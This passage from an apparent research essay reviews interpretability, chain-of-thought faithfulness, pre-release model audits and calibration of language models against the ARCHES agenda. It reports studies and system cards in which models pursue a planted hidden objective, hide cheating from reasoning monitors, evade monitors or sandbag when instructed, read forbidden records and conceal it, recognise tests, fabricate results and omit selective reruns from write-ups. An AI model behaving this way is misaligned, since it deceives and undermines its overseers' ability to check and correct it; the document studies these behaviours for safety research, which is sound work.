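A feature describes one place in the network, and an attribution graph shows how features at many places combine to produce an answer. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in March 2025 and applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They first train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a transcoder, which learns to reproduce what part of the network computes instead of what it contains. Substituting transcoders for those parts gives a replacement model made of labelled features. For one particular prompt, the researchers then hold fixed the pattern by which the network moves information between tokens, and add correction terms wherever the replacement differs from the original. With those fixed, the input to any feature is a plain sum, and the share that comes from an earlier feature s is

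contribution of s to t = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is how active s is and w_{s→t} is the strength of the connection. The features become the nodes of a graph and the contributions become its edges. The researchers delete the weak edges, group similar features, and read what is left.

For a prompt that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. To check that the original network had not just memorized a direct link from Dallas to Austin, the researchers replaced its Texas features with California ones, and the answer changed to Sacramento. They also found that the model picks a rhyming word before it starts writing the line that ends with it.

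This is an advance on anything Critch and Krueger could cite in 2020, but it is still far from enough to justify releasing a model. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and a person needed hours to understand the graph for even a short prompt. The correction terms stand for computation that nobody has explained. Each graph also covers only one prompt, and a developer has to decide whether to release a system that will receive billions of them.

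### Searching for something hidden

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested something closer to Direction 1 in 2025. They gave a model a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it. Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that imitates human ratings but makes systematic mistakes. Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents describing dozens of these mistakes, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of them. The model added chocolate to recipes that didn't call for it, and it also exploited mistakes it had encountered only in the documents.

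Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

The result shows that an audit with inside access can succeed, but not how much of the success was due to interpretability. The winning teams could also read the documents used to plant the objective, and an objective that arose by accident would leave no such documents. The auditors also knew there was something to find, whereas a developer checking a new model has to tell a model without a problem from one whose problem is well hidden.

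That same month, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results for sparse autoencoders. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including disguised requests unlike any in the training examples. Ordinary linear probes on the raw activations did this almost perfectly, but probes restricted to a few sparse-autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The autoencoder had evidently lost some of the relevant information. The team made further basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The test favored probes, because the researchers had labelled examples of what they wanted to detect. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful when researchers don't know what to look for.

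But sparse autoencoders have missed things in that kind of search as well. In the June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that it had tried and failed to use them to measure "grader awareness", or signs that a model represents itself as working for a grader. Other methods found plenty of it. Anthropic suspected that its autoencoders had no suitable feature, or that its method of labelling features was inadequate for such a complex concept. In April, Anthropic had also tried to explain why certain kinds of misconduct became more common during training, but it could not trace the changes to particular internal representations. Searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the bad behavior worked better in some cases.

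Much of the 2026 evidence on grader awareness comes from a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which replaces the dictionary of features with ordinary sentences. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation into a short description, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that training scores the pair on how closely the rebuilt activation resembles the original. The descriptions are uninformative at first and improve as the reconstruction does.

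These descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but the score doesn't directly measure whether they are true. A false detail doesn't lower the score if the activation can still be rebuilt from the description. Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate, and that a description shows which concepts the model associates with its situation but doesn't establish that the model is reasoning about them. Anthropic's researchers put more trust in a concept that recurs at different tokens, and they check the descriptions against probes.

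### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like the kind of explanation Critch and Krueger discussed, and they wanted such explanations to be faithful to the system's underlying reasoning in each decision.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 sets of tasks. The models justified their wrong answers in writing without mentioning the pattern.

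Models trained specifically to reason at length are better at disclosing what influenced their answers, but still not good enough. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

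Attribution graphs allow a more direct check. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other computing its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one. It probably learned to explain addition from textbooks and to do addition from practice, with nothing in its training to connect the two, so the inaccurate explanation need not have been an attempt to mislead.

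Critch and Krueger's warning about rewarding explanations for being convincing has held up well. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people became worse at spotting mistakes. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by about 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming problems. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often revealed this in its chain of thought. When they penalized reasoning that revealed the cheating, the model learned to omit it but kept cheating. Neither experiment was an exact test of the warning in ARCHES, but both could have produced evidence against it and instead supported it.

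A model's written reasoning is still useful for catching misbehavior because difficult tasks are hard to do without it, but it may be getting less useful. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that the new model was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitors, Astra could underperform on tests and sometimes commit sabotage without being detected. In one evaluation, telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to hide things, and OpenAI found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI also judged Astra better aligned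 overall than its predecessor, but concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

### Examining models before release

By 2026 Anthropic was examining the internals of its new models as part of the safety assessment before release. Critch and Krueger had this stage in mind for such examinations. The three system cards from April, June and September describe what Anthropic did.

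For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed worrying concepts, including deception, unsafe behavior, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by a route the developers did not intend). It sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature matching one of these concepts was active above the 99th percentile of a reference set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read the most worrying ones.

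The researchers also examined episodes from internal use. In one, an early version of the model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it without saying that it had seen it. It also widened its stated margin of error so that the estimate would look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search, which suggests that the breadth was an accident, but features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active when it chose the margin.

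Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The concealment features did not determine that decision. Almost all of the worst episodes came from earlier versions of the model. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the think tank IST, quotes Anthropic's judgment that the final model was "greatly improved", though reckless and deceptive behaviors "do not appear to be completely absent".

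The internal evidence that comes closest to bearing on release decisions is about whether models recognize tests. A model that behaves well only because it has noticed a test could pass every behavioral check. In April Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in its automated behavioral tests, and in most of those turns the model didn't mention being tested. The figure was about 0.3% in real use inside the company, or seven of some 2,700 turns. The researchers then weakened the internal directions associated with test awareness and ran the tests again. Misbehavior rose moderately, mostly because the model helped users with harmful requests more often, but it stayed below the ordinary level of two earlier Claude models.

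That experiment could have changed a decision. If misbehavior had risen sharply, the behavioral tests would have been worthless as evidence, and Anthropic would have had little else to go on. Instead, the experiment showed that the tests made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. In June Anthropic listed the results of similar experiments among its reasons for remaining fairly confident that it could test Mythos 5 for major problems. But it also measured test awareness with probes, with natural language autoencoders and by asking the model afterwards, and the three measures agreed only weakly, which makes it hard to be sure that test awareness has been suppressed.

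The June examination was more thorough in other respects. Anthropic ran probes on every transcript for most of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. To study grader awareness in programming exercises, it also sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and read a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of them. Awareness was common in exercises where Anthropic thought a model could most easily exploit an AI grader, and it increased during training. A monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

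The researchers then weakened the relevant directions. The model hedged less about minor decisions, advertised its own good conduct less, and declared less often that it was following instructions, and its reward fell. This showed that the representation helped cause habits that the graders rewarded. It was much less active in real use. I doubt anybody would have found this by reading transcripts. The consequences were small, however. The habits were mostly matters of style, the researchers had studied a different version from the one Anthropic released, and Anthropic changed nothing in training in direct response.

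For Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator used a natural language autoencoder to look for places where the model's activations did not match what it had written. People reviewed the results, which fell into ten patterns. In one, the model left out a caveat that its activations marked as important. In another, it reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action when it seemed to have already decided. Critch and Krueger had complained about this kind of after-the-fact rationalization in much simpler systems. Anthropic had seen similar patterns in earlier models and considered none of the ten a sign of significant misalignment.

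The September card raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", because of a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. People had discovered these incidents from what the models did.

The September examination has two more limitations. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, so they are indirect evidence about the version customers received. The investigator also mostly read transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already flagged, and a model that behaved perfectly while concealing a dangerous aim would have produced few such transcripts.

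Because the investigation started from flagged transcripts, the internal evidence also often adds detail to misconduct that is already visible. In one case the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that one version "wins decisively" in its test runs. An attentive reader could have worked out that the runs never happened, because the model could not run code in that conversation. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was making the result up, which added some evidence that the false claim was not an honest mistake. The descriptions were more informative about a long emotional-support conversation, where they repeatedly referred to scoring and evaluation although neither side had mentioned a test.

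By the standard of Direction 1, Anthropic has adopted the practice but has not yet obtained the assurance. Its researchers look inside a model before release, publish what they find, including embarrassing things, and have sometimes fixed training problems as a result. But in these three cases, no finding about the model's internals determined whether it was released, and nobody had said beforehand what finding would have stopped the release. Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 again has a section on the model's internals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, described the company's risk judgments more generally as "a function of vibes", but agreed that most of the resulting decisions were good.

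### The dispute over the field's worth

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and led the writing of the 2016 list of safety problems, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. A month later Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*.

Nanda argued that finding no sign of deception in a model does not show that there is none, because every current tool leaves part of the activation unexplained and the sign could be in that part. More capable systems may also represent things in ways that present tools cannot read. Researchers have few confirmed examples of a model deceiving people for its own purposes, so it is difficult to know whether a detector works. Because behavioral tests have serious gaps too, Nanda recommended using them together with transparency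 tools as layers of defense, without expecting high reliability from either.

The DeepMind team went further that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up complete reverse engineering of networks as its main goal. Its researchers would instead choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on tasks with checkable answers, and try the simplest method first. The experience with harmful requests had supported this approach, since a linear probe had beaten a much more sophisticated tool.

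Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, is among the researchers who have answered sceptics of interpretability. These researchers can fairly say that behavioral tests miss things, especially when a system can recognize a test. Some researchers also hope to use interpretability to build formal proofs about networks. A pragmatic program could neglect basic work that has no use today, and the use of transparency that ARCHES intended probably needs some of that work.

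I think the 2026 system cards support the pragmatists on method and the defenders on value. Much of the useful evidence came from simple directions and plain searches of training data, but Anthropic could hardly have measured unspoken test awareness from behavior alone. Nanda's objection still holds for deception. A developer deciding about release needs to know how often the tools miss a model's deception. Researchers can measure that on models with planted secrets, like the one Marks and colleagues built, but secrets that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

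### Whether the tools have sped up development

Critch and Krueger feared that interpretability would help engineers build more complex systems and then fail on the most dangerous ones. Some evidence supports the first concern. In 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues designed a new kind of language model partly by studying which small pattern-recall tasks existing designs could not do, and one of those tasks came from interpretability research. Anthropic monitors activations during training to find faults that engineers can then repair, which presumably makes its products better as well as safer. Investors have also backed companies that sell interpretability tools to other developers.

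Transparency research does not seem to have been a main cause of the growth in AI capabilities. Developers built very capable language models mostly by using more computing power, more data and better training methods, before anyone could trace how a model made even a two-step inference about Dallas. They do not seem to have needed interpretability to build systems that would otherwise have been too complex to manage.

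Critch and Krueger also warned of a gap between what developers can build and what they can inspect, and this half of their warning is more troubling. Anthropic counts Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's results for Astra point the same way. Neither company regards its model as anything like prepotent. But the gap can open even if interpretability has not sped up development, as long as development is fast for other reasons and inspection fails to keep pace.

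## What calibration research has achieved

A developer who can only partly inspect a system has to act on an estimate of how likely it is to be safe. In Direction 2, ARCHES called for calibrated estimates, including one for the system's alignment. Since 2020 researchers have learned much about why language models are overconfident and how training can reduce it, mostly by using questions with checkable answers.

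### Scoring a stated confidence

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and average the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |average confidence in b − share correct in b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence, of which 65 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 58 are right. Each bin holds half the answers, so

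ECE = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16

Nearly all of the calibration error comes from the most confident answers, which a user is least likely to check, but ECE doesn't show this because it is a single figure. It also can't be used to detect a model that gives every answer the same confidence, like a forecaster who gives every day a 30% chance of rain. This model got 123 of 200 answers right, so stating 61.5% confidence every time would have brought its ECE to zero.

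The Brier score partly fixes this. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If an answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model cannot change p(1 − p) by stating a different number, and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. When p is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 0.95 gives 0.27. Always stating 50% gives 0.25 whatever happens. The model in the example scores 0.28, so it would have done better by always stating 50%.

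Researchers often also report AUROC, a measure of ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking may be enough to decide which of a system's actions a person should review, but deciding whether to release the system requires probabilities that match how often it succeeds.

### What language models can report about their own answers

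A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question a researcher can read off the probabilities of the letters A, B and C. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, did this at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models' probabilities matched their accuracy well, and calibration improved with size. But the result depended on the format. When the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse.

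For open questions, which have no lettered options, the researchers had the model write an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and read the probability it assigned to "True". This separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, and it worked better when the prompt also included several other answers the model had produced to the same question. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The predicted chance of a correct answer rose when the researchers supplied a relevant document or a useful hint.

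This training might teach a model only which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, though the effect was small. Models trained on trivia could also rank mathematics and programming questions by how likely they were to answer correctly, but their probabilities on those questions were badly calibrated. This is discouraging for Direction 2, because a question about the alignment of a new kind of system is bound to differ from the questions the forecaster was trained on.

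After the text-prediction stage, developers usually train models on human preferences, which tends to damage calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that their preference-trained models looked miscalibrated, but the temperature adjustment Guo and colleagues described in 2017 repaired most of the damage on several tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and clearly worse calibration after it.

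Kalai and colleagues suggest why the first stage of training produces good calibration. In text prediction, a model's penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. If the model gave too much probability to some broad class of statements, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the mismatch. Later stages reward something else and don't have this built-in correction.

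Kalai and colleagues prove that good calibration at that first stage makes some false statements unavoidable. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model can be expected to give false birthdays at least 20% of the time. It has learned roughly how dates are distributed, so when it has to give a date, it produces a plausible one. A model could avoid the error by answering "I don't know", but training on text prediction alone does little to encourage that answer.

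Token probabilities have become less useful as models have begun to reason at length. Such a model has usually settled on its answer during its reasoning, before writing it out, so the answer's tokens get probabilities close to 1 even when the reasoning was poor. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) averaged the probabilities of the answer tokens in a small reasoning model and found an ECE of 0.36. The probabilities still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72.

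Most recent studies therefore ask the model to write down its confidence as a percentage. Even a customer with no access to the model's internals can do this. But training can push a written percentage up or down, as it can any other output.

### Rewarding guesses, and rewarding doubt

Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They blame the way developers grade models. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

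They propose announcing a confidence threshold t with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t shows that this is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so answering gains points on average only when the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold. A mistake loses 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75 and 9 points when it is 0.9. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering at the 75% threshold and loses 1 point on average at the 90% threshold.

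Announcing the threshold defines the correct behavior. A doctor and a quiz player want different amounts of caution, and without a stated penalty no single policy suits both. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add thresholds to the benchmarks they already compete on, because a separate honesty test has little influence if every other test rewards bluffing.

At least one prominent separate test, *AA-Omniscience*, does penalize mistakes. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it for the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. Abstaining neither adds nor subtracts points, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Claude Fable 5 had the top score on a 2026 leaderboard for the test, 43, with 65%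 of questions right, which implies that it answered roughly 22% wrong.

A low hallucination rate on the same leaderboard can mean little. The lowest, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which is tiny by current standards and presumably declined to answer almost everything it didn't know. Scores are also hard to compare over time. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed.

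Damani and colleagues changed the training reward instead of the benchmark. Their model writes an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. With the earlier algebra, the expected reward comes to

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence is again q = p, which leaves a reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty also encourages honest probabilities, but it can favor a wrong answer over an uncertain one. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so training could teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose.

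They tried the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with questions that require facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both paragraphs so that the model would often lack the facts it needed. Training with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward produced 63% accuracy, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed to be certain would have the same ECE and AUROC. Training with the calibration reward produced 62% accuracy, an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69.

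The benefit was smaller on six sets of unfamiliar questions. The original model had an average ECE of 0.40, which ordinary training raised to 0.46 and the calibration reward lowered to 0.21. That is a real improvement, but an average gap of 21 percentage points is still too large to take the model's stated confidence literally. The method also needs an answer key for training, and nobody has one for whether a powerful system is aligned.

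### Frontier models in 2026

Some recent models are quite well calibrated on ordinary test questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.067 for GPT-5, 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A human tester did better than any of them. Progress has been uneven. The ECE rose from 0.124 in Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.141 in Opus 4.5, then halved with Opus 4.6. The cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344.

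Calibration errors are larger on harder material. On tasks that involve filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found no model well calibrated. The best three, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average errors of 0.12 or 0.13. But GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008 at the highest confidence level, so a user could have accepted those answers and checked the rest. For most of the other models, high confidence was not a reliable sign that an answer was correct.

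Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) consists of 2,500 extremely difficult questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. It measures calibration with a root-mean-square error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them and so gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The first models tested had errors above 80%. By February 2026, the errors were 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

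The exam probably makes models look worse calibrated than they are. Its organizers accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it, which favors questions that models get wrong with confidence. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse also suggested that about 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and a model that is confident in the correct answer to one of those will look overconfident. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the two tests is still probably too large for the formulas alone to explain, and a model's calibration also depends heavily on what people ask it.

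Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found the same with a single model. On an easy chart-reading quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98% and was right 97% of the time. On questions that required combining facts from several financial documents, its stated confidence was still about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when it received only the relevant documents. The study had only 41 document questions, and some of its other conclusions changed with the grading method, so the comparison between the two models is less certain than the general pattern.

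The most demanding test measured calibration on research that nobody had done yet. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then spent up to three weeks trying to settle them. The researchers excluded eight conjectures that turned out to be already settled and five that had no clear or faithful formulation.

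The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of the other 87 conjectures, but it settled nine, with computer-checked proofs. The ECE was 0.51 and the Brier score 0.35, again worse than stating 50% throughout. The ranking was much better, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 75%, and five of the remaining 70. A mathematician with limited computing time could therefore have used the ranking to decide which conjectures to try first, but should have disregarded the probabilities themselves.

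Part of the overconfidence comes from how the list was compiled. Choosing the options with the highest estimates tends to select overestimates, even if the estimates are right on average. A developer who releases only the systems that look safe enough makes a similar selection, so the safety forecasts for released systems will tend to be too optimistic unless the developer corrects for this.

### Agents predicting their own success

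For an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, the relevant probability is the chance that the whole task will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then gave each result to another copy of the same model and asked how likely it was to be correct. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the overconfidence they found is similar in kind to what Khaitan and colleagues found in August.

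| Model and task | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | 62% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, programming (Kaddour and colleagues) | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, programming (Kaddour and colleagues) | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, programming (Kaddour and colleagues) | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, document questions (Sánchez) | 98% | 82% |

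Seeing more of the work did not reliably improve the estimates. Those made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, although with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. In one case, a model first estimated a 45% chance of success because it noticed that a crucial setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy solution, but the solution failed.

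Estimates made partway through were misleading in another way. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way into the task to 17% at three quarters, so it must have matched the true success rate of 27% at some point in between. But the estimates were still not much use, because they fell by more on tasks that went on to succeed (46 points on average) than on those that failed (38 points).

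Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs before it gave a probability reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The instruction lowered Claude's and Gemini's confidence more on failed tasks than on successful ones, though the sample was too small to be sure. It lowered GPT's confidence by about the same amount on both. Kaddour and colleagues reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01 by fitting a curve that converted its stated confidence into the observed success rate, which requires knowing how past tasks turned out.

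Other researchers get better results by relying less on the model's own statements. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates an agent's chance of success from earlier attempts at similar tasks. On AppWorld, where failed attempts often show no obvious errors, this scored 0.86 on average across four models, compared with 0.72 for asking the model. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla predicted success from the activations of small models during programming and database tasks. Their predictions beat methods based on the models' text output, which supports Critch and Krueger's view that calibration is partly a transparency problem.

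ARCHES's more modest use for calibration, getting a running system to stop or ask for help, is therefore partly within reach. Critch and Krueger doubted that perfect calibration was achievable, since every model rests on some wrong assumptions. They suggested studying how a system could use the knowledge that its calibration is imperfect. The fitted curves and the records of past attempts do roughly that, and they work best for tasks that an agent performs often and that people can check.

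A developer who relies on an agent's account of its work also needs to know what the account leaves out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had not seen. After adjusting for how much its method slowed training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable achieved none.

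The write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Fable's notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

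Owen and Bye could not tell whether this was cheating, confusion or incoherence. They note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. Calibration scores would not catch the problem, because they apply to explicit probabilities and the harm came from omissions that raised the reader's own estimate. People at Epoch AI found it by checking the runs and reading the models' reasoning. They could also compare the results with a published human method, but a safety assessor would rarely have anything comparable.

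### A probability that a system is aligned

ARCHES's more ambitious use for calibration required a prediction, before release, that a system is aligned or at least not prepotent. Two leading developers' recent verdicts take a different form. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low". In its card for Gemini 4 Argon, as quoted by the forecasting group FutureSearch, Google DeepMind lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as "CCL not reached" (CCL stands for Critical Capability Level). This describes what the model can do, so it is closer to the "not prepotent" half of ARCHES's demand, though the threshold is much lower than prepotence.

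FutureSearch itself puts the chance that a developer will report crossing such a threshold by late 2027 at roughly 30%, a forecast anyone can score when the time comes. Readers can't calculate a Brier score for "low", or tell from Anthropic's change of wording whether the risk had doubled or grown tenfold.

A developer can express imprecise confidence about alignment as a numerical range. There is a reasonable case for using words instead, because the evidence mixes behavioral tests, partial inspection and judgment, and a single figure such as 0.7% would suggest a precision that nobody has. But even a vague range, such as 0.1% to 5%, gives outsiders something to argue with, including whether the upper end is acceptable.

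The abstention rule needs a numerical probability because "low" risk does not tell a developer whether a system meets the threshold, whatever the threshold is. If the harm from releasing a misaligned system were 1,000 times the benefit of releasing an aligned one, t/(1 − t) would be 1,000 and the threshold about 99.9%. The developer should then release the system only if the chance of misalignment is below roughly 0.1%. People will disagree about the 1,000, and many would choose a far larger figure for human extinction.

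A record of safe releases could supply such a number only very slowly. If each deployment fails with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of n deployments without a failure is (1 − f)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, comes from setting this to 0.05:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 deployments without a failure, the upper bound f on the failure rate is about 14%. If the true failure rate were 14%, a run of 20 successes would still happen about once in 20 tries. Getting the bound below 1% takes about 300 deployments without a failure, and getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

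Critch and Krueger use a related calculation for natural disasters. No natural disaster has wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, so by Laplace's law of succession, a simple rule for predicting from repeated trials, the chance of one doing so in the next century is at most about 1%. After 20 safe deployments, the same rule gives a 1 in 22 chance, or about 4.5%, that the next one will be unsafe. This is lower than 14% because it is a single best estimate under particular starting assumptions, whereas 14% is a cautious upper limit.

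Their calculation about nature is plausible because, as they say, nature has not changed much in that time, but AI systems change with every release. Successive models from one company share data, methods and staff, so their successes are not independent, and a new model may have abilities that make the old record irrelevant. Three hundred safe chatbot releases would be little evidence that the first system able to run a company or design its own successor is safe.

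Developers could still build a record on smaller questions. Before a release, they could publish probabilities for events that outsiders can check within months, such as whether users will find the model deleting files without permission, or whether an independent evaluator will discover a kind of deception that the developer missed. These forecasts would show whether the people making the judgment are usually overconfident, which is what Alice wanted to know about Bob, but they would not establish that the model is aligned.

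All of this assumes that the system being assessed does not work against the assessment. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that 10% of systems of a certain kind are misaligned, and that an assessment passes 95% of the aligned ones and 20% of the misaligned ones. Among the systems that pass, the share of misaligned ones is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

So the assessor can report a 2.3% chance of misalignment and be perfectly calibrated. But if a new generation of systems can recognize the assessment, and the misaligned ones behave well enough to pass as often as the aligned ones, the true chance of misalignment among those that pass goes back up to 10%. The assessor will still report 2.3%, because its method and long record are unchanged.

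Using more AI models as assessors might not help much, since they can make the same mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict, before work began, whether each programming task would succeed. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but were right on only 13% of those. Nothing about the tasks gave the models an incentive to mislead.

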